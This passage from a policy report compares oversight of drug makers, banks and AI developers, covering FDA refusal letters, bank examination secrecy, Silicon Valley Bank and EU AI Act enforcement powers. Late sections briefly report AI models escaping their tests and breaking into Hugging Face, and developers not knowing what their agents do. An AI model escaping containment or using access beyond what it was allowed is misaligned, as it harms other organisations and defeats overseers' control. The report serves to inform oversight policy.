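A 2012 law also treats drugs as "adulterated" if the owner of the plant that made them delays, denies or limits an inspection. Shipping those drugs in the United States is then illegal, even if nothing is wrong with them. American officials can't force their way into a factory in India or China, but they can stop its products at the border, which works because the owner wants American customers.

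### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, sold generic medicines in the United States. A generic manufacturer has to show that its copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood as the original drug and stays stable until its expiry date. It doesn't have to repeat the original trials.

In 2004 Ranbaxy asked one of its managers, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data it had sent to regulators around the world. He found fabricated results for many products. His superior presented the evidence to directors, but the company didn't disclose the fabrication, and both men eventually resigned. Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name in August 2005.

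FDA inspectors visited two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants in February 2006 and found serious problems with the records. The agency sent a warning letter that June. It blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from the two plants in September 2008, and in February 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of them, Paonta Sahib.

Part of the fraud involved stability tests, in which a manufacturer is supposed to store samples and test them at set intervals, perhaps after three, six and nine months, to see whether the drug deteriorates. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary later admitted that it had given the FDA test dates months apart when some of the tests had taken place on the same day or within a few days of each other. Tests done that close together can't show how a drug ages. In May 2013 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million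 in criminal and civil penalties.

Americans kept taking the drugs for more than three years between Thakur's first message and the import ban. The FDA said in 2009 that it had no evidence that the products on sale failed their quality specifications, so the harm to patients may have been small. But the approval requirement hadn't stopped the fraud, because false data can satisfy a reviewer. Inspectors confirmed the fraud only after an insider had told the agency what to look for.

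Advance notice also gave foreign plants an advantage. The FDA usually told them weeks ahead that inspectors were coming, whereas American plants generally got no warning. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

### Confidential refusals

The FDA learns far more about a drug than it may tell the public. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and the drug act also prohibits it. The agency's rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential if the company hasn't announced it.

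Approval makes much of a drug's file public. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must publish its main review documents, including any important disagreements among its staff, within 30 days. When the FDA refused a drug, the public usually had only the company's account of the reasons.

An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish its refusal letters, but the agency didn't act after companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

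Peter Lurie and colleagues, who then worked at the FDA, could read both the letters and the companies' announcements. Their study, published in the BMJ in 2015, covered all 61 complete response letters that the agency sent about new drugs between August 2008 and June 2013. They broke each letter into separate statements about what was wrong and looked for matching statements in the company's press release.

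The letters contained 687 such statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. In 11 cases the company issued no press release. In another 13 the press release matched none of the statements in the letter. In 32 letters the FDA had asked for a new trial on safety or effectiveness, and companies mentioned this in 19 cases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug. Only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned it.

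The 14% figure gives every statement equal weight, and a company can fairly leave minor objections out of a press release. Leaving out higher death rates or demands for new trials is harder to excuse. The regulator had already refused approval, so the omissions couldn't change its decision, but they could still mislead investors and patients. An AI developer could mislead people in a similar way if it alone decides what to say about an outside review.

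At his confirmation hearing, Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, supported publishing the letters, but he didn't publish them. He later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them rather than industry objections.

### The decision to publish, and the pauses since

On 10 July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 refusal letters into a public database. This was a smaller change than the agency's talk of "radical transparency" suggested, because all the letters concerned drugs it had since approved and most were already public in the approval documents (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*).

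In a larger change that September, the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. By August 2026 the database held 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs.

In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing its drug rejection letters. It called the policy unlawful and complained that the letters disclosed sensitive details, including some about applications the companies had never announced. If the FDA kept publishing, the petitioner wanted it to warn each company first, allow ten days for objections and explain in writing any decision to overrule them (BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*). Companies had no reliable warning before this. The biotech company Capricor said the FDA didn't tell it before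 publishing its letter in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*.

The FDA suspended publication that month. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, left in May. On 10 July, days after the health department confirmed the pause, the agency posted 14 new letters.

Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, shares the industry's legal objection. She said that publishing some of the letters is "just not legal" under the agency's own confidentiality rules, although companies' inaccurate press releases drive FDA staff "crazy" (BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*). Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish the letters. The FDA also planned a rule to stop presuming that an application's existence is confidential.

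Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that on 12 November the FDA appeared to have paused the releases again. If so, the pause was short or partial, because the agency published a prominent letter five days later. By early December it had published two such letters from November, according to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*. The FDA therefore still publishes refusals, but it has stopped and started so often that nobody can count on seeing the next one. Publication of the NRC's inspection reports, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether the agency's leader is keen on it.

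Financial analysts think companies have become more candid. Disc Medicine, for example, published its letter alongside its own announcement. But Ritu Baral, one of these analysts, said she had not yet seen a formal quantitative study (BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). Companies also have a legal reason to be candid. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned companies that investors who sue could cite any discrepancy between a letter and a company's statements.

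#### Two refusals in November 2026

Summit Therapeutics announced on Sunday 15 November that the FDA had refused to approve its lung cancer drug, ivonescimab. The company attributed the refusal to the lack of a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, and pointed out that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. The FDA published its letter two days later, so investors could compare its reasons with Summit's. The drug had delayed the disease's progression, but 93% of the events behind that result came from patients enrolled in China, so the agency couldn't tell how far it applied to Americans. The FDA had warned Summit about this in 2023 and 2025, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection letter reveals FDA's deeper concerns about trial design, safety*.

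The second case shows why a company should also be able to answer the regulator. On 20 November Capricor announced that the FDA had refused for a second time to approve its cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The company's announcement cited insufficient evidence of effectiveness and "certain other clinical deficiencies", according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*.

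The FDA then took the rare step of issuing a public statement. After an inspection of the trial, it had concluded that there were unauthorised changes to the data analysis plan and violations of the procedures that keep doctors and patients from knowing who gets the real treatment. It considered the data unreliable beyond repair. Capricor denied this and said an audit it had commissioned found that nobody had manipulated the data (BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*).

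The FDA's statement also mentioned a separate letter that gave Capricor a chance to address the inspection's findings. Capricor said it never received such a letter and that the FDA had admitted including this passage in error (BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*). This shows that a regulator can damage a company with a careless sentence, though it doesn't settle the dispute over the data. A short fact-checking period might have caught the mistake without giving Capricor any control over the conclusion.

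### Fees from the companies it reviews

The FDA can see a company's data without relying on its goodwill, but it relies on the industry for money. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid much of the cost of reviewing their drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is now generally more than $4 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return, the FDA commits to finishing most reviews by a target date.

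Unlike the factories in Gujarat, a drug company can't choose a more lenient reviewer, and it owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. Any pressure on the agency would have to come from the industry as a whole, through the terms it accepts when the law comes up for renewal every five years.

The best-known evidence of a problem concerns the target dates. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were about five times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times. Because few drugs are ever withdrawn, the true ratio could have been anywhere from slightly above 1 to more than 25. The drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive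 a severe safety warning later. Carpenter and his colleagues suggested that reviewers under time pressure might miss problems.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and that the difference in withdrawals wasn't statistically significant once these were corrected. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. The agency also argues more broadly that a target date commits it to making a decision, which can be a refusal.

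Faster reviews also help patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the fee laws had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Their estimate depends on how much of the speedup was due to the fees, since review times had already begun to fall.

None of this shows that reviewers approve weak drugs to please the companies that fund them. The same law introduced the fees and the deadlines, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the money from the effect of the time pressure. If Congress imposed the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxpayers, reviewers might make the same mistakes.

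The industry's influence is easier to see in the negotiations over the FDA's commitments. Companies and the agency met 127 times to negotiate the terms of the next renewal, due in 2027, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'complete response letters'*. Congress has to pass the law, but by then the FDA and the companies have settled most of the details. The FDA consults patient and consumer groups in separate meetings.

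## Bank examiners: full access and secret findings

Bank examiners in the United States can look into everything a bank does, but normally neither the examiners nor the bank may make the findings public. A depositor can't read the examiners' report on her own bank, although anyone can look up the NRC's latest inspection report on a nearby reactor.

Three federal agencies conduct most bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, examines the companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines most of the other state-chartered banks.

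### What examiners may see

The OCC's main power goes back to the 1860s. The statute, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They don't need to suspect wrongdoing or know in advance which documents to ask for. If a company affiliated with the bank refuses to answer, the bank can face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and could lose its charter. The agencies can also issue subpoenas, and corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison.

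Examiners must visit most banks at least once a year, or every 18 months if the bank is small and healthy. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round. Charnock and colleagues cite these examinations as another precedent for embedded assessments of AI developers.

Congress has also removed one reason for banks to withhold information from examiners. A bank can give an examiner its lawyers' confidential advice and still have the right to withhold that advice from anyone who later sues it. AI developers don't have this protection when they share legal advice with private evaluators they have invited.

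Banks pay for their own supervision, as reactor operators do, but unlike reactor operators they can change regulators by changing their charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

There is good evidence that a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it. Federal and state examiners take turns rating many state banks on a fixed schedule, and both have full legal access. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reported in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. They thought this was partly because state officials worried about the local economy.

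### Outside experts under British law

Two regulators supervise Britain's banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees their financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers. Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, either can send a firm a written notice demanding information or documents that the regulator reasonably needs. A court can punish refusal as contempt, and knowingly giving false information is punishable by up to two years in prison.

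Section 166 lets the regulators commission a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. Either the firm hires and pays an expert whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or the regulator hires one and bills the firm.

Unlike the factories in Gujarat, a British bank can't appoint an expert the regulator considers too lenient. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't let officials veto the auditors that AI developers hire.

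These reports usually stay private as well. In 2014 the FCA ordered one on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The FCA published a summary in 2017, but the full report was not officially released until a committee of MPs published it in February 2018. The law restricts what the regulator itself may disclose without the firm's consent.

### Why the bank may not disclose the findings

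American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is known as CAMELS, after what it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners tell the bank about a particular problem in a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent.

All of this is confidential supervisory information. According to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), it is generally exempt from Freedom of Information requests, and a bank needs the agency's approval to disclose it, with some exceptions. An AI developer may try to keep an evaluator's findings private, but these rules restrict the bank itself, which isn't free to advertise even an excellent rating.

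If a bank doesn't fix a problem, its supervisor can ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which in banking is an informal enforcement agreement to make specific corrections. This agreement is also normally secret. The public finds out only if the supervisor goes on to issue a formal enforcement order, which it has to publish.

The traditional argument for keeping examiners' findings secret is the fear of bank runs. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years but promises to repay depositors on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them withdraw at once. Publishing a warning about a bank could therefore cause it to fail. Publishing a report on an AI model rarely carries a similar risk.

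The OCC also considers confidentiality necessary for candid exchanges with banks. Banks have to answer examiners' questions, but examiners don't always know what to ask, so legal access is more useful when the company also wants to help. Managers who expect their answers to be published may write less down and volunteer nothing.

Critics object that secrecy protects the supervisors as much as the banks. If examiners spot a problem and do nothing, nobody outside can complain. Investors also have to value a bank without knowing what its examiners, the best-informed outsiders, think of it. Some of the industry's supporters object too. One told the OCC and FDIC that heavy use of private findings had moved regulatory decisions out of public rulemaking (Federal Register, 2026).

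The statute does let the Comptroller publish a national bank's examination report, after 90 days' notice, if the bank hasn't acted on the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. It is unclear how often, if ever, a Comptroller has done so.

### Stress tests are public

The Federal Reserve does publish the results of its stress tests, naming each bank. In each test, it calculates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession and whether the bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If a bank started with capital worth 12% of its assets, weighted for risk, and the recession reduced that by 5 percentage points, it would end up with 7%, above the basic minimum of 4.5%.

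In May 2009, during the financial crisis, officials announced that 10 of the 19 largest American banking companies needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. No run followed, and most of the companies raised the money from private investors. This weakens the claim that bad news about named banks is too dangerous to publish. However, the Treasury had promised to provide any capital that investors wouldn't, so depositors learned about the shortfalls and the remedy at the same time.

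Stress tests also reveal less than an examination. They allow fair comparisons because every bank faces the same scenario, but they don't show whether a bank's managers ignore warnings or its computer systems are badly run. A published test may also be easier to prepare for, since banks that know more about the calculation can more easily arrange their assets to pass it. Banks have long wanted more transparent and predictable tests, and in September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed would soon consider a framework to provide them, according to Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SBV itirafı*.

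### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on government insurance, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank invested much of that money in long-term bonds when interest rates were very low.

Interest rates then rose sharply in 2022, which lowered the value of existing bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds pay 4%. SVB could ignore such losses as long as it kept the bonds, but not if it had to sell them to repay customers.

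The Federal Reserve, which was the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work in April 2023. These were some of the warnings it had on file:

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | Weak management of interest rate risk | Gave written advice or spoken comments, but no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in planning for cash shortages | Issued six findings, but left the rating alone |
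| May 2022 | Risk management "not effective" | Issued three findings |
| August 2022 | Widespread weaknesses in management and controls | Made their first downgrade since at least 2017, but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |

In mid-February 2023 staff briefed the Federal Reserve's board on the effects of rising rates and used SVB as an example of a large bank with significant risks. It isn't clear that the briefing changed how anyone supervised SVB.

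On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. The two amounts together equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

SVB then had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Many of them had little to do with the collapse, so the number overstates how well informed the supervisors were. The most recent findings on a list compiled by Reuters include some on cybersecurity and the management of outside suppliers.

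#### Why supervisors didn't force the bank to change

Supervisors had the legal power to do much more. They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

Several things slowed supervisors at the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve. They could change a rating themselves, but in practice they sought agreement from staff in Washington. In November 2021 they hesitated to downgrade the bank, which they had rated satisfactory only four months earlier. They also kept gathering evidence when they already had plenty. The bank's growth had moved it to a new supervisory team, while stricter rules for large banks took effect slowly. Its first official stress test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might not have caught the problem, because the Federal Reserve's main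 scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall.

People disagree about why the staff were hesitant. The 2023 review, overseen by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, partly blamed the lighter approach of his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required it. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

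A witness disputed this in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). He said supervisors were assertive enough, but about processes and governance rather than the risks that sank the bank. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) that the Federal Reserve's inspector general also put more of the blame on supervisory staff and didn't attribute their failings to the culture under Quarles.

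Bowman, who now holds Barr's old job as vice chair for supervision, had wanted an independent review since June 2023. *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026), given in September 2026, presented early results from one by the consultancy Starling. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributed the delay partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain they were right. It cleared Quarles, who had left the post in October 2021, and the 2018 deregulation.

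Quarles's departure is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff can keep old habits after a leader has gone. The early results mainly assessed three previous government reviews, as Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, and the full report wasn't yet public. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned Starling's ties to Quarles and pointed out that Bowman had voted for his 2019 rules. Barr, meanwhile, was criticising a predecessor whose policies he opposed. But according to both reviews, supervisors saw serious problems a year or more before the failure and waited to act.

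#### Would publication have helped?

The public learned about the findings only after the bank had failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) then made an exception in the public interest and released many of the confidential files with its review.

Investors could see from SVB's accounts for the end of 2022 that the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, while its shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. But outsiders didn't know that supervisors thought the bank managed such risks badly.

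The effect of publication would have depended heavily on its timing. In November 2021 deposits were still flowing into the bank and its bonds had lost little value. A public report then might have embarrassed the directors into fixing the problems, or led large depositors to move some money elsewhere without panic. In January 2023 the same report might have started the run two months early. The fear of runs is therefore a good reason not to start publishing when a bank is already in trouble, but a weaker reason never to publish.

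### What JPMorgan didn't tell its examiners

The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, when a trading group in the bank's London office was building up bets on the creditworthiness of companies. The bets tripled in three months to cover $157 billion of debt, and eventually lost more than $6 billion. The OCC learned how serious the problem was after newspapers wrote about it that April.

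A Senate investigation concluded in 2013 that the bank had left data on this portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC. The bank hadn't mentioned the portfolio's rapid growth, and it had answered questions with blanket assurances and totals that hid the losses. OCC examiners had also failed to follow up on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits, and they hadn't noticed that they were getting less information than before.

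JPMorgan paid about $920 million to American and British regulators in September 2013. Sixty-five examiners had the right to see everything at the bank, but they had depended on it to draw their attention to the portfolio at issue.

### A higher bar for findings since 2025

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published new principles that tell examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks". Bowman described this as sharpening the focus of supervision, not narrowing it. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, expanded them in April:

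- Examiners can raise a matter requiring attention on safety grounds only if the problem has caused significant financial harm or creates a "significant probability" of it.
- An enforcement action on these grounds needs an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, which means substantially more than significant.
- Anything less becomes a non-binding "observation". So, usually, does a serious problem that the bank finds itself and promptly starts to fix.
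- Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm repairs, and shouldn't wait to see whether the repairs last.
- Reviews that compare several large banks on the same subject now need a senior official's approval.

The OCC and FDIC made a similar rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026. A practice now counts as "unsafe or unsound", and so justifies enforcement, if it is imprudent and has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to. It also counts if it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The possibility of harm is no longer enough, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Examiners can still raise a matter requiring attention if harm "could reasonably be expected", or if the bank has broken a banking law. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule, but the law firm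 Crowell & Moring considers the Fed's standards comparable (*OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026).

Opponents told the two agencies that examiners would find it harder to act early, and that poor procedures can be a first sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this didn't match their experience, and cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on financial risks.

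The SVB case supports both sides. One of the Federal Reserve's new tests for significant harm is whether a loss would leave a bank short of capital with its assets valued at market prices, and SVB would probably have met it by the end of 2022. Its examiners might also have pressed harder about its bonds with fewer findings on suppliers and cybersecurity to follow up. In 2021, though, the evidence was mostly of weak planning and unreliable controls, problems that examiners may now have to treat as observations.

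If Starling is right that examiners failed to act because they wanted to be certain, the reforms may make them hesitate longer by asking them to estimate probabilities of harm. The April principles also encourage banks to report examiners who don't follow them. Senators have asked Bowman about reports that she pressured examiners or removed them from their roles after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. These allegations are unproven, and Bowman has introduced monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors.

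### Loosening the secrecy, mostly for banks

In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and then the OCC proposed to relax their confidentiality rules. Under the proposals, banks could share examiners' findings with affiliates, service providers and prospective merger partners without asking for approval each time (Simpson Thacher, *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*, 2026). The FDIC's existing rule generally requires prior approval (Orrick, *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval*, 2026). The OCC would also remove language suggesting that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime. It would also let trade associations publish aggregated figures from anonymised findings (Sidley, *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*).

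Examiners' files are also attractive to hackers because they can include maps of a bank's computer network and the results of attempts to break into it. In 2026, the three agencies promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises this information. Banks can't sue to enforce the promise, according to a law professor quoted in American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks*.

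Depositors and investors would gain much less from the proposals than banks would. The OCC's version would end the special protection for confidential findings after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), so the public might be able to read a finding from 2026 in 2051.

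## Legal powers over AI developers in Europe and the United States

The European Union got its first enforceable powers over frontier AI developers on 2 August 2026. By comparison, American bank examiners have been able to examine all of a national bank's affairs since the 1860s.

The European Union's legal powers over AI developers come from the AI Act of 2024, which regulates "general-purpose" models, those that can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't punish developers for ignoring them. Its AI Office spent that year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and the Commission still describes these talks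 as its first tool of choice. If they aren't enough, it can now demand information, get access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Documents first, then the model

Article 91 of the Act, as given in the European Commission's online edition, allows the Commission to request the technical documents that developers have to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

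Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member countries. The Office can do this to check compliance only if the documents have proved insufficient. That condition doesn't apply when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent expert advisers. The Commission can request access to the model through queries or other technical means, including the source code.

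An evaluator would learn little from source code alone, because a model's abilities are in its weights. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allow broader access, which may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity, so that the company doesn't learn the test questions.

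The Commission can therefore demand white-box access, but it lacks the NRC's right to enter premises. Articles 91 to 93 cover documents, models and systems, but they don't let officials visit a developer's offices unannounced or question its staff under oath.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with the developer under review, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution given the evidence from Gujarat, but it could count against the people with the most experience. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude candidates with recent contracts. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

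### Fines, withdrawal and secrecy

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, ignoring a request for documents or giving misleading answers, even if the developer was only negligent. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

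Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model, or recall it. Ignoring a request can also lead to a fine. A developer can instead offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Act gives the public less access to information than it gives officials. Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer has to justify its claims of secrecy, and the Commission can overrule them if the information isn't secret or there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The developer then has a week to object. This resembles the NRC's arrangement, in which the regulator judges what deserves protection.

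The NRC routinely publishes its inspection reports, but Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish an evaluation, so it could complete one without publishing anything. The Commission could probably publish an adverse finding without the developer's consent, since a finding isn't a business secret merely because it is embarrassing.

### Models that haven't been released

On a plain reading, the Act's powers to test a model don't cover one that its developer hasn't yet placed on the EU market. Article 92 gives access only to general-purpose models, and the definition of these excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*). Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development before that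 point. A developer could therefore refuse to hand over a model it is still testing.

The Commission gets some information before release, because a developer must notify it upon knowing that a model in development will be one of the most advanced. The Commission could then ask the developer questions in a dialogue, but the notification doesn't give it access to the model.

The Commission may also be able to stop a launch. The implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has found what looks like an infringement. The Commission could therefore block a model that it had no right to test. A developer might challenge the measure in court, because Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 don't mention interim orders, and an implementing regulation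 can't normally create powers that the underlying law lacks.

It is harder to say whether the EU's AI Act covers the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were internal to OpenAI. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

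The official's reading has some support. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory notes that guide its interpretation, exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if this use doesn't affect people's rights. A break-in at another company may well affect them. But "placing on the market" ordinarily means supplying a product, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face. Only a court can settle this. Even if the Commission is right, its power over an internal model would begin after the model had escaped.

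### The first requests

By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right for all of them if Borak's report is accurate. Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

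- One concerned safety and security, including the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Developers of some of the most advanced models received it.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data and hadn't joined the informal talks.

At first the Commission didn't name the recipients. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

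On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped their tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described the step to journalists in Lisbon a few days later. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

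Any information power is limited by what the developer knows. Even a truthful developer can't report a model's escape it hasn't noticed, and a fine for misleading answers won't improve its monitoring unless the regulator also examines that monitoring. METR examined the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation.

In October, several news outlets described the Commission's inquiries as an investigation. Virkkunen was more careful in November, saying that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. That isn't surprising after only four months, and the OCC's bank examiners also start with milder measures than revoking a charter.

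### What the code of practice asks about outside evaluators

Virkkunen told the journalists that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who must do it. The requirement for outside testing comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta refused in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act but can show this in another way.

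The code requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). There are two main exceptions: a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Under the code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues tried to turn these phrases into guidance developers could follow. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. The AI Office could interpret the code differently.

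The code also protects independent researchers who test a model after release. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model and publishing their findings, provided they act responsibly. The signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protection is the clearest publication right in the European rules, but it doesn't cover evaluators who see a model before launch under a contract.

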